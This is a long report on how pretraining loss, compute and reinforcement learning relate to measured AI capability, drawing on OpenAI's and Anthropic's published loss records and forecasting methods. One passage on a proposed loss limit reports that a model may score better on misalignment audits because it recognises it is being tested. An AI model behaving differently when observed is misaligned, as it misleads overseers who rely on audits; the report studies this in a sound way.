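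The evidence comes partly from exams with known distributions of human scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the law school admission test, by 0.5 on the SAT, and by 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, a graduate school admission test. Greenblatt guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation on competitive programming and on a mathematics contest with each step, from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar.

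Greenblatt says the estimate has "huge error bars". People who take an exam are not a representative sample of a profession, and models may be unusually good at exams. The exam comparisons also measure only quality, so they don't support the figures for copies and speed. The estimate is in terms of effective compute, which includes improvements in algorithms as well as hardware, and it can't be easily converted into task length.

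### Why task length grows faster than the loss falls

The table lists the effect of one doubling of compute, with each figure converted from a published exponent or slope. The last row shows what would happen if the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss.

| Estimate | What doubles | Effect of one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, all models | Training compute, while algorithms also improve | Tasks 1.6 times as long |
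| The same post, four GPT models | Training compute, while algorithms also improve | 1.4 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, within families | Training compute alone | 1.37 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's trend | All research and training compute | About 2 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, through capability scores | Training compute alone | 1.5 times |
| Redwood Research | Effective compute | 0.36 human standard deviations |
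| Errors proportional to reducible loss | Training compute alone | 1.1 times |

For models to complete tasks 1.6 times as long with each doubling of compute, their error rate per step has to fall by 38% per doubling, an exponent of about 0.7. Under the Chinchilla law, the reducible loss falls by only about 10% per doubling, an exponent of 0.15, or 0.18 in the corrected fit. If errors fell no faster than that, completing tasks five times as long would take between 8,000 and 35,000 times the compute, instead of ten times.

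Part of the gap comes from algorithms and data that improved over the same years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that algorithmic progress produced 46% of the growth in time horizon (range 31% to 71%). Reducing the exponent of 0.694 by 46% leaves 0.37, or 1.3 times per doubling. Reducing it by 71% or 31% instead gives 1.15 or 1.4 times. The adjustment is rough because the 46% and the exponent come from different sets of models. Whitfill's 1.37, which needed no adjustment, is near the top of that range. Better algorithms therefore seem to explain a third to a half of the 0.694, and the remainder is still more than twice the exponent for reducible loss.

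Much of what remains may come from the difference between general text and useful tasks. The reducible loss averages over every kind of token, while a software task depends on particular skills, some of which improve much faster. Krajewski and colleagues' direct forecasts gave an exponent of 0.37 for school mathematics problems. If errors per step on longer tasks fell at that rate, each doubling of compute would multiply the length of tasks a model can complete by 1.3. GPT-3's loss on three-digit addition fell faster still, by about 42% per doubling of model size.

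Post-training also raises capability. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3. At 5 points per doubling of time horizon, the 6.6-point difference corresponds to tasks about two and a half times as long, with no change in pretraining. When Sinha and colleagues asked the two models to add up lists of numbers, V3 managed only a handful without written reasoning, while R1 managed more than 100. The highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Pretraining also improved during that time, so post-training can't account for the whole difference.

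Post-training could also make the slope steeper. On GSM8K, Ruan and colleagues found that asking models to write out their reasoning helped more capable models much more than weaker ones. If reinforcement learning works the same way, a better base model would benefit from its lower loss and also gain more from the training that follows.

Leaving reinforcement learning out of compute estimates also exaggerates the slope, because its gains are then attributed to pretraining. Commenters on the LessWrong post noted that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above a line through the older GPT models. One added that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so even a complete count of operations would understate its share of chip time.

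Estimates of algorithmic progress are also consistent with some advances having improved abilities without lowering the loss. The compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given time horizon fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and the compute needed to reach a given capability score fell by a factor of about 6. But the estimate from capability scores ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, so the differences could also be noise.

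### Minutes as an uneven scale

The conversion factors also depend on the scale used to measure capability. Over the range where they hold, a doubling of compute adds a fixed number of points to the ECI and multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, so the same models would appear to improve linearly on one chart and exponentially on the other. Equal steps on either scale are not necessarily equally important. The ECI's spacing comes from its assumed S-curve, under which a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%.

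METR's time-horizon curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models on METR's tasks, and let the relationship between difficulty and human time bend wherever the data required it.

Task difficulty hardly rose with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length. The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures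 tried, and most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The local conversion factor must therefore vary. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of ability, it will lengthen the time horizon by a larger factor inside the flat stretch than outside it. GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes is inside the flat stretch, so extending the line through four GPT models, which ends at GPT-4, could give misleading predictions for later models.

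The finding is less of a problem for averages over the whole range. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where the values in minutes are inaccurate.

METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. The link between human time and difficulty is also weaker in some other kinds of work, such as understanding video, where METR found only a low correlation. A factor of 1.4 or 1.6 per doubling applies to software tasks that take people minutes or hours, and it could be quite different for projects that take weeks.

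## OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records against capability scores

Most evidence on how loss relates to capability comes from open models, because commercial developers rarely publish their losses. OpenAI did so in November 2026 and Anthropic in December, so outsiders can now compare loss with capability for some of the strongest models. A change in one often came without a matching change in the other. OpenAI's loss barely changed for almost three years while its models became far more capable. In 2026 its loss began to fall about seven times faster, but its capability scores did not improve any faster.

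### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's record covers 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all scored on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. Pachocki wrote that publishing the losses would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this.

OpenAI was already using this measure when it developed GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The developers tracked the model's loss on a code repository that they had deliberately kept out of the training data, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. They had come to distrust public benchmarks because models had often seen the same questions, or close variants, during training.

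Pachocki links a loss of about 0.99 to GPT-3.5, about 0.91 to GPT-4, and about 0.76 to a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) gives the same figures. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, meaning each model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

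OpenAI matched these abilities to losses after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The ability levels also reflect post-training, since people knew GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as finished products. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 but could do much more, so a loss of 0.91 does not correspond to a single level of ability.

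### The change of pace in 2026

Cotra and Denain plotted the losses by release date and fitted a line with one bend. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out of the fit an unreleased internal model, whose loss is 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is more than a year's progress at the pre-February 2026 rate.

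The figure of 7.1 depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range across fits as roughly 4 to 10. The earlier slope is so small that a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of 10.

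Progress before 2026 was also uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to the reasoning model o3. Mowshowitz notes that it had still changed little by GPT-5.2 and started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The main exception to this plateau was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876. The slope of 0.022 therefore averages one large early drop with a long, almost flat stretch.

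### Anthropic's record

Kaplan responded with the losses of Claude models since 2023. Anthropic also measured them on its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023) to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

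The table lists models for which 机器之心 reports both a loss and a capability score. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
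| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss curve bends much less than OpenAI's, although 机器之心 describes it as turning sharply downwards in 2026. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From April to November 2026, it fell by 0.022 a year among released models, or 0.043 if the strongest internal model is included. On these rough figures, the acceleration is about twofold and comes almost entirely from unreleased models, though a different dividing date would change the ratio.

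METR reached a similar view in an update to its November analysis. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

### Different abilities at the same loss

The clearest separation of loss from capability is in OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025. The scores below are again from AECI.

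| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. OpenAI therefore gained more than twice as many points from post-training as from a larger base model, although GPT-4.5's post-training may also have differed from GPT-4o's.

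GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code clearly better than o3 did, but its capability score was 12 points lower. Its loss was also close to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI developed after moving to reasoning models. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores rising 10.5 points while loss stayed constant. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, the gain in score for a given fall in loss varied even over a few months. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose 4.7 points as loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, it rose 2.8 points as loss fell by 0.005. The internal model of August 2026 had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower.

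Comparing scores between the two companies requires more caution than comparing them within one, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which probably favours Claude.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning does not change the base model's measured loss, but it can change how the model uses its predictions. A model that has to answer at once must do all its work in the computation that produces the first token of its answer. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use each result in the next step, and a longer answer gives it more computation. Reinforcement learning can teach it habits such as dividing a problem into parts, checking a step or abandoning a failed approach.

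None of this makes it much easier to predict the next line of somebody else's code. In overfeed.news's summary, Pachocki makes the related point that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. But benchmarks usually don't limit how much a model writes before it answers, so a model that makes good use of extra tokens can score far higher than another with the same loss. The open model DeepSeek-R1 outscores DeepSeek-V3 for the same reason.

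Kaplan's pairs of models are striking, but there are only a few of them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the average effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after its training data ended, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted a linear formula:

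ECI = a + b × (pretraining loss) + c × (release date)

The constant c, the yearly gain in capability for models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as total progress (35% to 75%). The formula fitted the data closely, with an R² of 0.90.

GPT-4o and o3 came out about a year apart, and 22 points is roughly three times Ivanov's yearly figure. The two figures are consistent because GPT-4o had no reasoning training and o3 did, whereas every model in Ivanov's sample was already a reasoning model. The open-weight figure therefore measures continuing improvement after the first large gain. It also includes the effects of every change other than loss, such as better training data and longer reasoning, so it is an upper limit on what reinforcement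 learning contributed over that period only if those other changes did no harm.

Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models could also change the estimate considerably, but 52% stayed within the margin of error in every variation.

### How well a limit on loss would hold back capability

These findings matter for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits that include pretraining loss. In 机器之心's summary of the case for this measure, loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number, it does not reach a maximum as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning. It can also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

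A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. If Ivanov's open-weight result applied to the leading companies, a fixed limit on loss would at most halve the rate of progress. Developers under such a limit would probably put more effort into post-training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

Kaplan adds that companies could raise their measured loss at little cost. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. None of these changes has to make the product worse, and customers do not pay for low loss. To lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors could detect more easily.

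This objection applies mostly to future figures. When OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models in their records, they faced no limit that gave them a reason to make the loss look high. The historical curves are therefore probably more trustworthy than measurements made under a binding limit would be.

Kaplan also expects that a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which may be harder to align. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so its lower score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

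### A faster fall in loss without faster gains in capability

Capability improved faster during the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several trend curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

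In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in its own METR Capability Index, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

According to Kaplan's figures, capability rose by 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, which at the same rate should have added about 50 points. The score rose by only 27, even though OpenAI had also had more than a year to improve its post-training. This estimate of the shortfall is rough, because it relies on a single early pair of models and assumes a constant relation between points and loss.

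On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation. They think models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens. Using output tokens more effectively can raise benchmark results even when the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on these two strengths in different proportions over time, and both capability indexes let models use output tokens freely.

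Suppose, as an invented example, that better use of tokens added 12 points a year to the index in 2024 and 2025, and better base models added 2. If base models then added 9 points in 2026 and better use of tokens added 5, the index would rise by 14 points in all three years, despite a sharp break in the loss trend.

Kaplan acknowledges a finding by OpenAI that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. This gives some support to the idea that lower loss lets a model do more with each token. A direct test would score successive models while limiting each to the same small number of output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, those scores should have risen slowly in 2024 and 2025 and much faster in 2026.

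The hypothesis is weak on timing, because it needs gains from the use of tokens to have slowed just as gains from base models sped up, and by about the same amount. That might happen if OpenAI moved staff and chips from work on token use to work on base models, but the hypothesis does not require such a move. METR publishes such notes with less review than its research reports, and the three authors offer the explanation only as a possibility.

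Simpler explanations are possible. The faster fall had lasted only about nine months when METR wrote, so there were few models in which to detect a change in the index. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If the hardest benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish well between the best models, the scores could fail to show an acceleration. OpenAI may also still be learning how to get the most from its newer base models.

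### Why the loss began to fall faster

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's chart bends at about the same time. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. That is enough time for several overlapping training runs or for one very large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. OpenAI could have solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used chips it had accumulated in the meantime.

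gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It has the advantage of accounting for the flat years as well as the steep fall. It also suggests a different way to read the chart. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.04 a year on average. That is nearly twice METR's earlier slope and about a quarter of the later one. If the work of several years arrived together, this average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either slope, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

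More compute is part of that account, but steady growth in compute could not have produced the change alone. METR earlier estimated that frontier training compute doubled every six to ten months, or 1.2 to 2 doublings a year. If compute alone drove the loss, a sevenfold acceleration would require at least seven times as many doublings, because each successive doubling removes less loss. Compute would then have to double eight or more times in a year, a several-hundredfold increase. A one-time jump in compute is much more plausible if OpenAI's pretraining runs had stopped growing while its stock of chips kept growing.

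AI-assisted research could have sped up the discovery of better methods. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026, with unusual access to internal evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports METR's conclusion that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

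METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, each with the help of one of two randomly assigned models. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show the speed-up over working without AI, and it used one narrow task with a result that is easy to measure.

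A twofold gain in research speed is far too small to explain a sevenfold change at OpenAI. It is closer to the change in Anthropic's loss, but Anthropic could have achieved that in other ways, such as training larger models. The timing also weakens the research-speed explanation, because the models around OpenAI's breakpoint came from research done largely in 2025, when AI assistants were weaker.

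Capability scores are also inconclusive. Anthropic's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and many observers credited coding agents. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores had accelerated by about the same factor in 2024, before agents could have helped much. Each company's scores accelerated only once, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI did.

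The bend in OpenAI's chart could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord, who had earlier criticised the returns to scaling, raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the result but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from cl100k to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary, and this could have hidden progress in the early years. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, it would have raised the loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale, a real improvement of about 0.05 on GPT-4 that the chart does not show. The earlier slope would then be steeper and the contrast with 2026 smaller. But the tokenizer change cannot explain the fall in 2026, which came long after it.

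Critics have also objected that the text is all code, which companies now emphasize more in training. Ivanov's data partly answer this objection. Losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text correlated strongly across the 19 open models, and the choice among them made no difference to the main result. However, the correlations were sometimes weaker for individual datasets, and the held-out code is a single dataset from one company's codebase. Later OpenAI models might also have unusually low loss on this code if recent ones helped write it.

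Anthropic also found some acceleration, on different code, so OpenAI's is less likely to be purely an artefact. But Anthropic's acceleration is much milder, so the size of OpenAI's probably has causes specific to OpenAI. A backlog of research and chips best fits this difference. AI-assisted research may also have contributed, but only the companies have the records that would show how much.

### Why neither record gives a loss per doubling

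Calculating how much each doubling of compute lowers loss requires knowing the compute used to train each model. OpenAI plotted its losses by date. Raschka welcomed the chart but would like to see it redrawn with training operations on the horizontal axis.

The only compute figure for Anthropic is a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, which most of its 2026 models did not exceed. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, adds that many used far less. The ceiling does not show whether Fable 5.2 took ten times as much compute as Fable 5, the same amount, or less. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability, so loss is now a much better guide to a model's ability than its training compute. He thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

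One could use a scaling law to estimate the increase in compute from the fall in loss, but the result depends heavily on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company can estimate well. The table below applies the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 to the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, using three assumed values for the irreducible loss. These are illustrative calculations, not published findings.

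| Assumed irreducible loss | Doublings of effective compute | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 9 times |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 60 times |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 2,600 times |

All three values are possible because they are below 0.732, the value for OpenAI's best internal model. The exponent also comes from models trained on ordinary text in 2022. Even a correct answer would be in units of effective compute, so it wouldn't show how much came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

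The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 allows a slightly better guess, because both models used the same tokenizer. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, which is 3.3 to 4.9 doublings. The 0.08 fall in loss is then 0.016 to 0.024 per doubling. This is close to the 0.018 to 0.024 nats calculated for Chinchilla, but the two ranges come from different texts with different irreducible losses, and OpenAI has never confirmed Greenblatt's guess.

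## How forecasts from loss and compute have turned out

Forecasts have been most accurate for loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Forecasts of average benchmark scores have usually been off by a few points when extrapolating over smaller increases in compute, and forecasts for single tasks have been off by much more. Nobody has shown that they can predict with similar accuracy which new abilities will appear at which loss.

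### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test. The company could not afford to try many settings on its largest model, so it developed training methods that behaved predictably at every scale and used small training runs to forecast the large one. For the loss, the researchers fitted a scaling law with a floor:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the forecast covered more than 13 doublings. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The test text came from OpenAI's codebase, as it did for the loss record of 2026.

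OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate and shows it on a chart, but gives no figure for the error. The result is still impressive, because a small mistake in the estimated floor matters more the further one extends the curve.

The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass its tests. Averaging over a group of problems, the researchers fitted

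average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where α and k are positive constants. Krajewski and colleagues later used the same form in their direct forecasts. The smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, a distance of ten doublings.

Small models solve some problems so rarely that nobody can measure their pass rates. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. Four of the other five forecasts were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

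The formula averages the logarithms of pass rates, so an accurate forecast does not directly give the overall score. If a model passes one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. The method also has no data to fit on problems that small models never solve, which is where a new ability would appear. OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether it made others that failed.

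### A trend that reversed

On one task in the same report, small models' results were misleading about how GPT-4 would perform. In this task, Hindsight Neglect from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $200. It loses $70 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won.

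*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the worked examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost. A model can therefore learn the wrong rule, that a bet was right if it won. The test questions use good bets that lost and bad bets that won to show whether the model learned that rule.

Accuracy on one task fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast that extended the earlier results would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI had not published a forecast for this task and offered it as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. Wei, Kim and colleagues had already found similar reversals in PaLM, so a forecaster in 2023 could have known that a reversal was possible, but not at what scale it would happen.

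### Average scores and single tasks

OpenAI could train small models by the same methods as the large one, but outsiders usually have to work with published results from models that different companies trained in different ways. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well benchmark performance can be forecast from such results, using 11 model architectures that covered five orders of magnitude of compute.

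Owen extrapolated benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute. Forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult part of BIG-Bench, were off by 6 percentage points on average. Forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18 points but were still much better than chance.

Under the direct formula with an exponent of 0.15, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% by about 11 points. An error of 6 points would be about half of that gain, and an error of 18 points would exceed it. Owen's forecasts for averages were therefore useful but rough, and those for single tasks could easily be wrong about whether a model would improve noticeably.

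The post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* reports an even more discouraging result for single tasks. On both BIG-Bench tasks and individual MMLU subjects, those that improved quickly from a small model to a medium-sized one did not tend to improve quickly from the medium-sized one to a large one. For Google's PaLM, gains between 8 and 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in gains between 62 and 540 billion.

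This comparison is harsher than necessary. If the medium-sized model scores five points too high on a task by luck, the first gain looks five points too large and the second five points too small, which lowers the correlation and can hide a real pattern. Three models also give far less information than the many used to fit a curve. Owen's test is fairer but also easier, because a forecaster can predict a task's score fairly well without knowing how fast it is changing.

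Developers who had small models matched to their large ones have made more accurate forecasts than Owen. Meta extrapolated to almost 4,000 times the compute of its small training runs and slightly underestimated the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC-Challenge. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by up to 6.7 times, with an average error of 2.0 points.

### The Direct Approach

All of these forecasts needed earlier scores on the same benchmark. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to forecast without them. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, converts loss into the length of text that a judge must read to tell a model's writing from a human's. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* uses a version of the same idea, with an ideal judge.

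The method's main assumption is that a model must be competent if nobody can tell its work from an expert's. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell apart from another grandmaster. Most games are over by then, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also play brilliantly in a way no human would, so the method estimates how much compute would be enough, and a developer might need much less.

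For a judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence, their formula reduces to

tokens needed ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / (L − E)

The reducible loss, L − E, is the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.20 nats of evidence. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average evidence in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. The slowdown is how many times more text a human expert needs than an ideal judge.

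With the published coefficients, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 360. Halving the reducible loss doubles both token counts and, under the same coefficients, takes about 90 times the compute.

Using this to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, requires choosing a slowdown and a length. Barnett and Besiroglu asked colleagues at Epoch AI for estimates.

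| Quantity | 15th percentile | Middle of the distribution | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human slowdown | 10 | 53 | 289 |
| Tokens before a judge can tell | 3,100 | 21,000 | 142,000 |

The middle values, which follow from the shape of the distributions, imply about 10³⁵ operations when combined with Chinchilla's published coefficients. If the two estimates are independent, the 15th to 85th percentile range is roughly 10²⁸ to 10⁴². These totals are calculated from the paper's inputs because Barnett and Besiroglu published their result as plotted curves. The paper gives no date, but an accompanying notebook converts compute into dates using assumptions about algorithms, hardware and spending.

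The original distribution gave some probability to transformative AI needing less than 10²⁵ operations, a level developers had already reached without producing it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore shifted the distribution upwards, and they called the results highly preliminary.

The forecast is also very sensitive to the scaling law. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the same middle values imply about 3 × 10³² operations, roughly 400 times fewer. The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla itself differ by less than 0.04 nats, but the Direct Approach extrapolates them far beyond any data.

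### The Direct Approach after reasoning models

Some of the method's problems were visible from the start. A reader commenting on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an online discussion of the approach, objected that loss on random internet text need not equal loss on scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the Chinchilla law applies only to the models and data used to fit it. The reader also argued that important new papers go beyond everything written before them, so the formula might measure only the ability to restate known things coherently.

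The second objection is harder to answer. A model could get very close to human text on average and still fail on the few sentences that make a paper valuable, because most of the words in a paper are not the discovery. A perfect imitation would have to include real discoveries, since a judge with unlimited knowledge would notice false or unoriginal results, but nobody expects a perfect imitation.

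The method also has no term for the improvement in reasoning models that comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task rather than for resembling human writing. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had almost the same loss on OpenAI's code, even though o3 was far more capable. If the irreducible loss were 0.6, the formula would imply that a judge needs less than 1% more text to identify o3 than GPT-4o.

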